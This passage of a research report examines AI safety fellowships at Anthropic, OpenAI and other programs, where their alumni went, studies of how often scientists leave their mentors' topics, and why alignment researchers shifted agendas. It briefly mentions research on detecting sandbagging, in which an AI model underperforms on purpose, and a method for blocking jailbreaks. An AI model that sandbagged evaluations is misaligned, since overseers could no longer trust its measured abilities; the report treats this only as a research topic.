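The lower figures suggest that the early cohorts' high numbers were hard to sustain as the program grew. They don't prove that later fellows did worse, since a fellow can turn down an offer or produce a paper without publishing it. Anthropic doesn't break the figures down by topic, so they don't show whether the fellows it hired kept working on their mentors' problems.

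### OpenAI's pilot

In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a similar scheme, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026) reports a weekly stipend of $3,850 and up to $15,000 a month for computing, the same amounts Anthropic pays. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors and must produce a substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, by the end.

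OpenAI describes its fellows' research as independent and lists priority areas rather than projects. These include safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, privacy, oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. The company also wants applicants from social science and human-computer interaction, so its fellows may have more varied backgrounds than Anthropic's. How much freedom they have will depend on what their mentors agree to supervise. The first cohort started only in September 2026, so there are no results to judge this by.

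OpenAI offers its fellows desks in Berkeley at Constellation, a research center that also runs the Berkeley workspace for Anthropic's fellows. Fellows at the two companies may therefore work near each other and hear about the other company's research agenda.

### Programs with outside supervisors

Programs such as LASR Labs, Pivotal, ERA and PIBBSS depend on supervisors, many of whom work elsewhere. Organizers influence the topics mainly by choosing which supervisors to invite. Constellation's Astra Fellowship, which Evans recommends, works the same way. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, fellows spend five months in Berkeley with expert mentors and Constellation research managers. Constellation reports that over 80% of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety.

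A program with outside mentors can still have a fixed subject. The first Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, a three-month program on how AI systems and people can work together, ended in Cape Town in April 2026. AI Safety South Africa ran it with support from a foundation devoted to that subject, which had chosen the field before any mentor proposed a problem. According to Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, the organizers accepted about one applicant in 100, and the ten fellows had mentors from Google DeepMind, the University of Toronto, MIT and other institutions.

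ERA, which runs a fellowship in Cambridge, publishes testimonials from twelve fellows in *Alumni outcomes*. One fellow from 2025 credits the program with a large effect on the *Deep Ignorance* project, because advice from a research manager, visiting speakers and other fellows led them to show the work to people at frontier companies. This influence was on who saw the research rather than on its topic.

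Fellows at GovAI, a research center on AI governance, have more say over their topics. They do a project "of their choice", according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025). GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) reports that some fellows in the January to April 2026 cohort took up entirely new subjects and others extended earlier work.

| Program | Supervisors | Limits on the topic | Length | Fellows |
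|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship | University advisers | An interest in AI's long-term effects | Up to five years | 40 (2018–2022) |
| Future of Life Institute, doctoral | University advisers | The institute's definition of existential safety | Five years | 17 listed (2022–2026) |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Mainly Anthropic researchers | Projects that mentors pitch | Four months | Over 200 (since early 2025) |
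| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | OpenAI researchers | The company's priority areas | Under five months | First cohort, 2026–27 |
| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship | Researchers from several institutions | Cooperative AI | Three months | 10 (2026) |

Anthropic has had 200 fellows for four months each, which comes to about 67 years of research. Open Philanthropy has had only 40, but if all of them drew money for five years, it paid for about 200 years. The doctoral grants may therefore have funded more research, while Anthropic has met many more people when they were choosing a first topic.

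### Where 647 fellows went

Most programs report only on their own alumni. *Where do AI safety fellows go* tracks people from nine programs, none of them a laboratory fellowship or doctoral grant. The compiler searched LinkedIn profiles by hand and found 647 people who listed at least one of these "late-stage" fellowships, meaning programs that could lead directly to a job. The nine were MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, PIBBSS, Apart, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and two focused on job placement, Talos in policy and Tarbell in journalism.

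About 80% of these alumni work in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. *Where do AI safety fellows go* describes both results as rough. The compiler produced them quickly, partly with AI tools, and judged case by case whether a job counted as AI safety. The compiler also estimated that 4.5%, around 30 people, worked at frontier laboratories outside the safety teams.

The profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni. A reader pointed out that MATS claims 446 alumni, more than twice the 218 in the dataset. People who have left the field have less reason to list a safety fellowship on their profiles, so the true share working in safety is probably below 80%. The data also don't cover research agendas.

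Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had held at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before the program in question and 72 had done one after, so at least 13 had done both.

| Program | Profiles | Any other fellowship | One before | One after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 20.6% | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 20.3% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 29.8% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 25.4% | 11.9% | 14.9% |
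| Talos | 62 | 32.3% | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 21.2% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 25.8% | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |

ERA fellows were about twice as likely to do another fellowship afterwards as to have done one before, while the reverse was true of MATS fellows. The compiler concludes that ERA sends fellows on to other programs. That seems right, although the ERA figure is based on 17 people.

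The true share of repeat fellows is probably higher than 21.5%, because people often leave junior programs off their profiles. The dataset also seems to miss some overlaps, since it records nine direct moves between GovAI and IAPS but lists only four of the 12 IAPS alumni as having done any other fellowship.

### Who gets the credit for a repeat fellow

The simplest problem is double counting. Suppose that two programs each report 40 alumni working in safety, and that ten of those people attended both. The reports add up to 80 people, but there are only 70. Funders can also count the same person twice. Some of Open Philanthropy's 2022 fellows also held a fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, and the two funders split the cost of those fellows equally.

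Agendas are harder, because there is no obvious way to divide the influence. Several researchers from earlier sections turn up again in the fellowship lists:

| Researcher | Other training | Fellowship | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Tamkin | Doctorate with Noah Goodman, Stanford | Open Philanthropy, 2020 | Anthropic |
| Collin Burns | Jacob Steinhardt's group, Berkeley | Open Philanthropy, 2021 | Anthropic |
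| Adam Gleave | CHAI | Open Philanthropy, 2022 | Founder, FAR AI |
| Johannes Treutlein | Evan Hubinger's MATS stream | Future of Life Institute, 2022 | Anthropic |
| Lisa Thiergart | Alex Turner's MATS stream | Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Doctoral fellow, Oxford |
| Alex Cloud | Alex Turner's MATS stream | Anthropic | Anthropic |

The table can't show how common such paths are, since it includes people because their names recur.

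Treutlein held his doctoral fellowship at Berkeley between Hubinger's stream and a job at Anthropic, where Hubinger also works. MATS and the institute both list him. If his present topic came from Hubinger, the grant kept him in research long enough to return to it. But his years at Berkeley may have influenced him more, and a list of employers and dates isn't enough to determine which did. For Cloud, the likely source of the topic depends on the project. It is Evans and Marks for *Subliminal Learning* and Turner for his work as Turner's co-mentor.

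Selection makes the problem worse at each step. A second program's mentors choose among people whom a first program has already trained, and they may well prefer those who already know their subject. When such a fellow later continues the second mentor's agenda, the first mentor may be mostly responsible. Looking only at the 508 people in the dataset with a single fellowship would avoid this but introduce a different selection bias, since some of them got a job offer right away and didn't need another program, while others applied again and were rejected.

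People also have reasons to do a second fellowship that have little to do with research. One reader of the analysis wondered how many fellows come back mainly for the money, and another compared repeat fellowships to the several internships that undergraduates do. Someone who needs three more months of income may take whichever topic is on offer. In that case, we can learn little from the second mentor's agenda about what the fellow wanted to work on. To check for this, a researcher would have to record each fellow's topic before and after every program. The compiler is looking for collaborators on a related question, how many fellows would have entered the field anyway.

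### The argument over laboratory fellowships

Laboratories offer newcomers more than a stipend. Anthropic provides about $60,000 for computing per fellow over four months, whereas the Future of Life Institute gives a doctoral student $10,000 for research expenses. A laboratory's researchers also know which problems are urgent. One early fellow developed a method that blocks whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of examples, and Anthropic says this became a key component of the safeguards on its more dangerous models. A university student could have had the same idea, but would have found it much harder to get a company to use it.

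Over a third of Anthropic's fellows have joined the company. Anthropic uses the application form to filter for people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic".

However, fellows mostly work without the laboratory's internal systems. Anthropic's fellows mostly use open models and the public interfaces to commercial ones, while OpenAI's get credits for its models but no internal access. This weakens the claim that they work on current problems, since they learn about those problems through their mentors. It also means they can continue the same research elsewhere.

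Fellowships run by a laboratory may teach new researchers to see that laboratory's priorities as the field's. Anthropic's fellowship restricts method more than subject. Its list of safety topics covers most experimental agendas, but its fellows do empirical projects, so a newcomer who wants to work on agent foundations would have to go elsewhere.

The company's priorities can also change. Anthropic has extended the program from safety to five workstreams, including security, economics, computing performance and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning fellows may build training environments for safety, or environments that make Claude more capable in a field they know well. Anthropic supports the fellows on capabilities projects itself, while Constellation helps run the safety and security work. Anthropic is working to separate the applications, but for now everyone applies through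 the same portal, so someone who applies because they are worried about AI could be offered work on making it more capable.

The Future of Life Institute says it wants a research community free of financial conflicts of interest, so it penalizes fellows who take the jobs that Anthropic's fellows hope for. Each sponsor tries to influence where its fellows go next, and neither is a neutral source on how the other affects new researchers.

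OpenAI's critics suspect that its fellowship stands in for safety work the company has dropped. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that the announcement came hours after *The New Yorker* reported that OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams, including the superalignment team, which had been promised a fifth of the company's computing power. That team's co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He is now the first name on Anthropic's list of mentors. The Next Web argues that the fellowship keeps outside researchers at arm's length and does nothing to rebuild the internal teams. The timing may be a coincidence, but the criticism about access applies whatever OpenAI's motive was.

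The laboratories' answer has to be inferred from their descriptions of the programs. When Anthropic launched its pilot, it argued that safety research needed more people and "a diversity of perspectives", and that many able engineers didn't know how to get into the field. Its fellows aim to publish so that others can check and build on the results. Anthropic also says it has supported many more fellows to work full-time on safety at other organizations. OpenAI says it wants research relevant to the wider community.

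If a little over 35% of fellows join Anthropic, most do not, and the later work of those who don't would be the best evidence of whether the fellowship narrows fellows' research. Anthropic sets the priorities of the fellows it hires, so it would not be surprising if they stayed on the same topics. If fellows who went to universities or non-profits also kept to the topics Anthropic had pitched to them, the fellowship itself would be the more likely cause.

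## How often students in other sciences leave their advisers' topics

Seven of the 15 doctoral alumni on CHAI's list now work on a safety agenda other than assistance games. Whether that is high depends on how often students in other sciences leave their advisers' topics. Researchers have estimated this, mostly for the life sciences, chemistry, physics and mathematics, by linking records of who supervised whom to publication records.

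### Complete departure is rare

The most direct evidence comes from chemistry, neuroscience and physics. In *Exaptation*, Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024) analysed about 500,000 mentorship records and the papers that mentors and mentees published between 1960 and 2021. The records come from Academic Family Tree, a website where volunteers enter who trained whom, and cover about 80,000 scientists with at least 20 papers each.

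For each mentor and mentee, the researchers built a network of the pair's papers, linking two papers if a later paper cited both. An algorithm divided the network into densely connected clusters, and each cluster of ten or more papers counted as a topic. A mentee who worked on three of the mentor's topics and one new topic would have a new-topic share of 1/4.

To follow whole careers, Xing and colleagues looked at people who had first published before 1990. In all three sciences, mentees who worked only on new topics were the smallest group. Among the most-cited 20%, a majority worked on both their mentor's topics and new ones. They were less likely than mentees in general to work only on their mentor's topics, and slightly less likely to work only on new ones.

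Alignment students seem to leave their advisers' topics more often than this, but the two counts measure different things. Lawrence Chan, for example, co-wrote a paper on assistance with his adviser, Anca Dragan, then turned to interpretability and evaluations. Xing's scheme covers a whole career, so it would probably count him as having worked on both old and new topics. The CHAI tally counts him as "moved" because it classifies people by their recent main work.

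Xing and colleagues call a mentor's topic primary if it took up more than the median share of the mentor's papers, and secondary otherwise. In their first ten years, mentees earned about as many citations from primary topics as from secondary ones, and fewer from new topics. Citations from new topics overtook those from primary topics only after about 20 years. CHAI is ten years old, so its alumni who have changed agenda did so early by this standard. But citations take time to accumulate, so the scientists had probably started on their new topics well before their citations reflected the change.

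The data also leave out anyone who began working independently early on and then left academia. Xing and colleagues concede that some of the movement away from mentors' main topics may reflect a general rise in topic switching across science.

### Whether leaving pays

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, studied which students go on to do celebrated work by following 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. Because good mentors attract good students, they formed groups of six mentors who were similar on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a prize. Students who graduated before the prize could not have chosen the mentor because of it.

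Students of the future prizewinners had about 2.1 times the other students' odds of winning a prize. Both groups took first jobs at universities of similar rank, which supports the claim that they began with similar talent.

Students whose topics differed more from their mentor's were also more likely to win prizes, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become "superstars", and those who wrote a larger share of their papers with the mentor were less likely to do so. The article gives its formula for how much a student's topics differ from the adviser's in an appendix. It doesn't report how many students left their mentor's topics, so it has no rate to compare with CHAI's.

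The matching also supports this second result less strongly. It makes the mentors comparable, but within each group the students who left may have differed from those who stayed. Unusually able students may be more willing to leave and more likely to win a prize. Ma and colleagues think that prizewinning mentors pass on tacit knowledge, such as how to choose a problem, which students can use on their own topics, but they did not measure this knowledge directly.

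They also cite an older study of 62 highly productive mentors, who overwhelmingly named people with careers nearly identical to their own as their most successful protégés. Mentors' lists of notable alumni, including MATS mentors' lists, could have the same bias and make agendas look more durable than they are.

Ding, Liu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists' Early-Career Performance*. They studied 11,289 new biomedical professors in the US, trained by 5,632 advisers. In their first ten years as professors, those whose research overlapped more with their adviser's won more of the main federal grants for independent researchers, published more and received more citations, and their work was no less disruptive. Ding and colleagues also credit tacit knowledge, but they think students gain most from it by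 staying close to the adviser's agenda.

The two results may describe different stages of a career. A grant in the first decade rewards someone who can start quickly, while prizes and academy membership usually come later. Zeng, Bu and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training*, which covers 239,931 pairs in the biosciences. They define topic continuity as the share of a student's training topics that reappear in later papers, so a student who published on four topics in training and later returns to one scores 0.25.

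Among people who published in highly cited journals at all after graduating, those with above-median continuity published 0.35 more papers a year in such journals than otherwise similar people over the first five years. They published 0.29 fewer a year over ten years and 1.03 fewer over 20 years. The comparison measures topics and papers over the same years, so it can't show whether narrower interests caused the lower output.

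Zeng and colleagues therefore also measured continuity in only the first three years and output afterwards. For each additional tenth of their training topics that researchers kept, they published on average 3.7% more papers in years 4 to 10 and 2.5% more in years 6 to 20. Keeping old topics for a while seems to help, or is at least associated with success.

Ding's result suggests that, besides being free to choose their topics, the three professors on CHAI's list may have stayed close to its founding agenda because doing so made it easier to get funded as new professors.

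### Students with two mentors

Many alignment researchers have learned from more than one person, which complicates any score of closeness to a single mentor. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, compared keywords in the papers of 18,856 biomedical researchers, mostly in or near neuroscience, with those in the work of their doctoral and postdoctoral mentors. Researchers did better in academia when they drew on both mentors and the mentors' subjects overlapped moderately. The postdoctoral mentor mattered more to success than the doctoral one.

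Erdem Bıyık's career, at Stanford and then Berkeley, follows this pattern, but his two sets of mentors worked on closely related problems, so there may have been less to combine. Nina Panickssery combined more distant agendas. She was officially Evan Hubinger's trainee but used Alex Turner's technique, and both mentors would get credit under Liénard's keyword method.

Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and neighbouring fields. They found that people with several doctoral supervisors did better than people with one. But having supervisors with very different expertise was riskier, because it raised a student's chances both of later training many students and of training none.

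### Students, style and collaborators

Wuestman measures success by the number of students a person trains. *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Nunes Amaral, 2010) had earlier applied this measure, which it calls mentorship fecundity, to mathematicians, using data from the Mathematics Genealogy Project. Mentors who trained few students had protégés who trained 37% more students than expected. According to R&D World, Amaral attributed this to the limits of a mentor's time and concluded that "mathematicians later in their careers should not be training graduate students".

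Fecundity measures how fast a lineage grows but not whether it keeps its topic. A mathematician's fecundity would be the same if every student had changed subject. Applied to alignment, it would rank Neel Nanda, who has mentored about 60 people, far above Dylan Hadfield-Menell, although Hadfield-Menell has more clearly continued the agenda he learned. The 37% figure also would not transfer easily, since a MATS mentor can take on several trainees for three months without having to supervise them for five years.

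Students also seem to pick up their adviser's writing style. *Writing Style Similarity Reflects Academic Genealogy* (2026) compares 2,501 adviser–student pairs with random pairs from the same field. Students and advisers were 39.9% closer in style than the random pairs when measured with a language model tuned for the comparison, and 12.6% and 14.5% closer with two openly available models. Students of the same adviser at different institutions were 30.4% closer on the tuned model, while people who shared only a doctoral university were 3.2% closer. Some of the similarity could come from subject matter, because an adviser and student usually share a topic narrower than their field.

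Most alignment research is closest to computer science, but the studies that cover that field measure collaboration with advisers rather than choice of topic. *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022) groups graduates by how long they keep publishing with their adviser. Some stop almost immediately, others taper off within about five years, and the rest keep collaborating heavily for at least ten. The first group had the most academic success, and the last was less likely to have a long career. This may be because weaker researchers need their adviser's help for longer. Graduates who stop publishing with their adviser can still work on the adviser's topic.

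Hong, Liu and Ni (2026), in *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes*, examined whether graduates later wrote papers with their adviser's collaborators but without the adviser, using 250,838 adviser-student pairs at 312 US universities. In mathematics and computing, the odds of this were 24% higher for students of late-career advisers than for students of early-career ones. The Berkeley ties behind the MIT paper on assistance games in conversation are similar. An adviser's contacts can therefore carry an agenda after the adviser has stopped taking part, though Hong and colleagues didn't check what the new collaborators worked on.

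### When a leading scientist dies

An agenda may last because the evidence supports it or because its leader is still there to defend and fund it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, separated these explanations by studying the premature deaths of eminent life scientists. A death removes the leader without changing the evidence, so later differences between that subfield and similar ones whose leaders lived are largely due to the loss.

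Azoulay and colleagues studied 452 such scientists in a 2015 working paper. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published far fewer articles, while articles by everyone else rose by 8.6% on average. The new articles drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited, and many came from people who had not previously worked in the subfield. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that intellectual, social and resource barriers keep outsiders away while a star is alive, and that outsiders enter mainly where the remaining community is less hostile to outside ideas.

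The fall among collaborators is the stronger warning for alignment, because these were established scientists who knew the topic well and still published less on it once the leader was gone. Some may have done so because they lost a coauthor or a grant rather than because they lost interest. Several alignment agendas have only a handful of researchers around one founder, and they would have few outsiders ready to replace those who left.

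Samuel Bowman's move to Anthropic is the nearest equivalent among the groups here, but he remained available as a coauthor. Nanda's change of agenda differs in another way, because a living leader who changes his mind can take his collaborators with him.

### Measuring the alignment groups

These studies define closeness in different ways, and some of their methods would work better than others on alignment researchers.

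| Measure | Used by | Main difficulty in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters of papers that later papers cite together | Xing and colleagues | Needs at least ten papers per topic and years of citations |
| Distance between the wording of titles and abstracts | Xing and colleagues, as a check | Vocabulary changes when a field adopts new systems |
| Share of training topics that reappear | Zeng and colleagues | A database's topic labels may be too broad to separate agendas |
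| Keywords shared with each of two mentors | Liénard and colleagues | Agendas change their names |
| Papers written with the adviser | The study of computer scientists | Measures collaboration, not topic |
| Content links between papers around one scientist | Azoulay and colleagues | Few agendas lose their leader suddenly |

The wording measure is the most promising because it doesn't depend on citations. Xing and colleagues used SPECTER2, a model that turns a paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar lists for papers with similar content. They averaged the distances between every paper by the mentee and every paper by the mentor. By this measure too, the most cited mentees were at a moderate distance from their mentors.

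Joint papers would make the average distance misleadingly low for trainees with short careers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mentor has three papers, one written with a trainee, and the joint paper is 0.1 from each of the other two. The trainee then writes two papers of her own, each 0.4 from all three of the mentor's. Her average distance is 0.29, because the joint paper is at zero distance from itself and close to the mentor's other two. If she had written 30 papers of her own at the same distance, the average would be 0.39, although her topic would be no further from the mentor's. The calculation for alignment trainees should therefore leave out joint papers.

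Even then, the papers' wording could skew the scores. A model that compares abstracts might rate Hadfield-Menell's 2016 paper on robots as very different from the 2025 paper on chatbots that explicitly extends it. It might also rate two unrelated chatbot safety projects as similar because both discuss prompts and fine-tuning. A person would still have to read a sample of the papers to check the scores.

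Databases of academic papers also miss much of the field. John Wentworth's and Turner's ideas, for example, spread largely through online posts. The wording method could include these posts if someone collected them, but a citation network would leave many out because other researchers often cite them informally.

Trainees who join companies are a larger problem. The mentorship studies mostly follow people who kept publishing: Ding's sample contains only professors, and Xing's only people with at least 20 papers. An alumnus who works on model safety at OpenAI may publish rarely, so a study like these could omit him or wrongly count him as having left his adviser's topic. Four of CHAI's 15 listed alumni are at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so such a study could omit or misclassify about a quarter of the group.

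The studies also cover doctorates and postdocs, which last years. They allow a rough comparison with CHAI and NYU, but not with a 12-week MATS stream or the five-week ARENA program.

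## Why alumni changed topics: evidence, jobs, funding or fashion

Many alumni of these groups and programs now work on topics their mentors didn't teach. Five explanations are plausible, and each predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Evidence: results made the old agenda look less useful | People leave after the results appear, whoever employs them |
| Jobs: employers wanted other work | Trainees of one mentor split up by employer, and trainees of different mentors converge on the same employers |
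| Money and compute: some topics were easier to pay for | Topics with grants and access to models grow, and people who stay with other topics have unusual support |
| Fashion: people copied what was prestigious | People crowd into a topic once leading researchers take it up, and stay after the evidence turns |
| The mentor moved first | Trainees change after the mentor does, and to the same topic |

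The same person may have changed topics for more than one of these reasons. For example, a striking result might persuade a researcher and also lead a company to hire a team to follow it up.

### From agents and theory to language models

Before 2022, much alignment research was about reinforcement learning agents in simulated worlds or the mathematics of ideal agents. Most of it is now about large language models. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 70 technical organizations with founding dates and a rough headcount for each, which its author estimated from team pages, LinkedIn and publications. Adding up the groups that are still active gives these totals for five of its categories:

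| Category | Active groups | Started in 2022 or later | Full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 10 | 9 | 122 |
| Evaluations | 3 | 3 | 100 |
| Language-model safety | 14 | 8 | 82 |
| Reinforcement-learning safety | 3 | 0 | 29 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 2 | 8 |

CHAI and David Krueger's group are two of the three organizations under reinforcement-learning safety. Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT, which has applied assistance games to chatbots, is under language-model safety. The categories are crude because each organization gets only one, so all 40 people counted at Anthropic are under interpretability. Another 190 people, including those at Google DeepMind, are in a miscellaneous category that the table omits.

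About 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. At the estimated growth rate of 21% a year, there would be around 730 by now. Non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, grew from about 100 people to 500. One reader suspected that the 2025 figure for technical work was far too low, because earlier estimates had always needed to be revised upward.

These numbers show where the field grew, and it could have grown there without anyone switching topics. If all 29 people in reinforcement-learning safety had already been there in 2022, their share of the field would have fallen from about 10% then to 5% in 2025 without any of them moving. Newcomers who started on language models could account for much of the shift. The list can't show whether the older groups shrank, because its author assumed that each organization had always been its present size.

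The 2025 edition of the yearly map of the field counts research by agenda instead. These are some of its entries for the year to November 2025, with the number of papers and posts in each:

| Agenda | Estimated full-time researchers | Papers and posts listed |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 100+ | 57 |
| Sparse coding (including sparse autoencoders) | 50–100 | 44 |
| Capability evaluations | 100+ | 34 |
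| Reverse-engineering networks | 100–200 | 33 |
| Reinforcement-learning safety | 20–70 | 11 |
| Natural abstractions (John Wentworth's agenda) | 1–10 | 10 |
| Debate | – | 6 |
| Vanessa Kosoy's learning theory | 3 | 6 |
| Assistance games | – | 5 |

By this count, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists about eleven times as much work on red-teaming as on assistance games. Its headcounts don't fit the total of 600, mainly because it counts more than 500 people in iterative alignment alone, including companies' ordinary post-training teams.

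The map probably exaggerates the shift. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry and say they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone can already write a paper about. That favours experiments over slow theory. Comparing editions is also risky. The number of links rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, partly because the compilers looked harder. An agenda can also disappear from the map while people are still working on it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) left out a researcher from the 2023 edition who studies how social instincts might be built into AI, though he was still working on the same problem. The compilers added him back after he commented.

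### Before or after the results

If evidence drove people out of assistance games, a negative result should have come before they left, but none of the CHAI papers covered earlier reported one. The agenda's best experimental result, AssistanceZero, appeared in 2025, after most of the alumni had left. Lawrence Chan had moved to interpretability and then evaluations by January 2023, only weeks after ChatGPT's release, so his change of direction began too early for ChatGPT to explain it. These students may instead have had evidence about the theory's relevance. Language models were improving much faster than anyone could scale up assistance games, and a student could reasonably conclude that the most important systems would not look like the ones in the theory.

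At NYU, the order of events counts against the idea that alumni changed topics because of the evidence. The group kept working on debate after its two failed experiments in 2022, then dispersed even though its later results were better. Samuel Bowman's move to Anthropic and the end of short-term jobs explain the timing better.

Interpretability is the strongest case of evidence leading researchers to change topics. Neel Nanda's team published negative results on sparse autoencoders in 2025, before it changed priorities. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* also lists critiques by others, including a paper whose title states that sparse autoencoders can "interpret" randomly initialized networks, which have learned nothing. Another paper found that two autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

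Yet sparse coding still has the second-most papers of any agenda that year. Fashion would explain this, as people would keep using a popular tool after its weaknesses became known, but so would the months it takes to finish a paper. Some of the 44 papers are critical of sparse coding, including the one about different features, so the count measures attention more than belief.

### Who hired them

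Three employers created about 100 jobs in evaluations within a few years: the UK AI Security Institute (50), METR (31) and Apollo Research (19). *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* dates all three to 2023. Chan and David Rein went to METR, Joseph Bloom is at the UK institute and Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo. The four came from CHAI, NYU and the MATS streams of Nanda and Evan Hubinger, yet all ended up testing or auditing models, as we would expect if jobs drove the change. The evidence explanation also fits, since these organizations exist because funders and governments had become worried about what new models could do.

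Nanda's trainees allow a closer comparison, because they learned similar tools and then took different jobs. Arthur Conmy and Josh Engels joined his team at Google DeepMind and changed priorities when it did. At the UK institute, Bloom has used white-box methods to look for sandbagging. He seems to have learned his tools from Nanda and taken his research question from his employer. One person is weak evidence, though, and he may have chosen the institute because he wanted to work on that question.

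The same problem affects the contrast at CHAI between the professors, who kept or adapted its founding agenda, and the alumni at laboratories, who mostly didn't. A graduate who wants to keep working on assistance games has a good reason to become a professor. The jobs explanation also fits Adam Gleave poorly. He founded his own organization, so no employer assigned him a topic, but he still changed topics.

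Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said of his own company, "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything." But a laboratory can influence what its researchers study without giving orders, by deciding whom to hire and which teams to keep.

Trainees in theory have few potential employers. The list has only eight full-time researchers in agent foundations, and it records that MIRI closed its technical research, which had ten researchers, in 2024. That year MIRI appears instead on the list of non-technical organizations, under advocacy. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) credits the release of ChatGPT with making policymakers and others far more willing to discuss extinction risk. Thomas Larsen went from Wentworth's stream to MIRI and then into advocacy, as the institute did, but the available dates don't show whether he was following it.

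*Have we already lost?* (2026), whose author co-wrote the original proposal for companies' responsible scaling policies, estimates that Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, up from a plurality in 2024. The list gives Anthropic 40 of about 600 people, or 7%. The list's author admits he may have undercounted the laboratories, but the gap is so large that the estimate depends almost entirely on the skill weighting, which nobody has published. One reader called the estimate an exaggeration, and another thought it plausible for technical work but false for policy and forecasting.

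### Money and access to models

In his 2026 retrospective on AI alignment, *What just happened*, former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo argues that Open Philanthropy's money and the ideas of people close to it have shaped the field. Commenters agreed that a single large funder distorts a field. One thought the conflict between Open Philanthropy's agenda and that of the field's founders mattered more than the number of funders.

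The 2025 map only partly supports the funding explanation. It lists Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, as a funder of sparse coding, red-teaming and evaluations, but also of assistance games and Kosoy's learning theory. The foundation also invited proposals for $40 million of technical research across 21 areas. Money therefore reached unfashionable agendas. Kosoy's agenda has four funders and three researchers, so funders alone were not enough to make it grow. But the map doesn't record how much each funder gave, so a small grant to theory would look the same as a large one to interpretability. The foundation also paid for the map, though that seems unlikely to have affected the entries.

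A shortage of compute is a poor explanation for the decline of theory, because mathematics needs almost none and researchers without money for computing should have moved towards it. Access to the best models explains more. A commenter on *Have we already lost?* pointed out that most of the worrying behaviours don't appear in small models. Laboratories also publish late or not at all, so an outsider may spend months on a discovery already made inside one. This would push people towards laboratories, or towards topics they can study through a public interface, but not towards any one agenda inside a laboratory.

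No employer could easily reassign the people who stayed with an older agenda. Stuart Russell has his own center, Hadfield-Menell has a university post, and Kosoy has grants. Wentworth works on his own program, and *The Plan* (Wentworth, 2023) still put the theory of agency and abstraction first. Anyone with that freedom could also have changed topics, so the support allowed them to stay but did not give them a reason to.

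### Did the mentors move first?

Mentors did not change direction before their trainees often enough to explain why the trainees changed topics. Larsen left theory while his mentor, Wentworth, stayed. Rohin Shah finished his doctorate in 2020 and went into other safety work, while Anca Dragan was still co-writing papers on assistance games in 2025. The four people listed under iterative alignment after pretraining in the 2025 map are Shah, Dragan, Gleave and Jacob Steinhardt. Two CHAI alumni, Shah and Gleave, have therefore arrived at the same topic as Dragan, one of their mentors, but the students left assistance games first.

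Bowman moved from oversight to control and related problems. His former colleagues didn't follow him, and Rein and Julian Michael went into different kinds of evaluation work. Nanda's team is the only clear case of trainees moving with a mentor to a new agenda, and even there the trainees helped make the change.

### What researchers say about their own moves

Several people have published their reasons, and jobs and money come up more than one might expect. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, the blogger rmoehn says he ran experiments on interrupting reinforcement learning agents in 2016 and 2017, while he was a research student in Japan. He then spent a lot of time seeking a job or internship at an alignment organization. He wrote software partly to persuade one to hire him, applied unsuccessfully to another, and improved that organization's code anyway. A grant from Paul Christiano paid for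 a few months' work on a program that answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones. He gave up before the shift to language models, so the shortage of jobs predates it.

In *Retrospective*, the founder of the start-up AISafety.com explains that he left software development after concluding in 2021 that advanced AI might arrive soon. He built the company around the idea of aligning models that already outperform people at narrow tasks. He blames its failure on the rapid improvement of language models and the ordinary difficulty of start-ups. The evidence that affected his work was about his product and did not change his view of the alignment problem.

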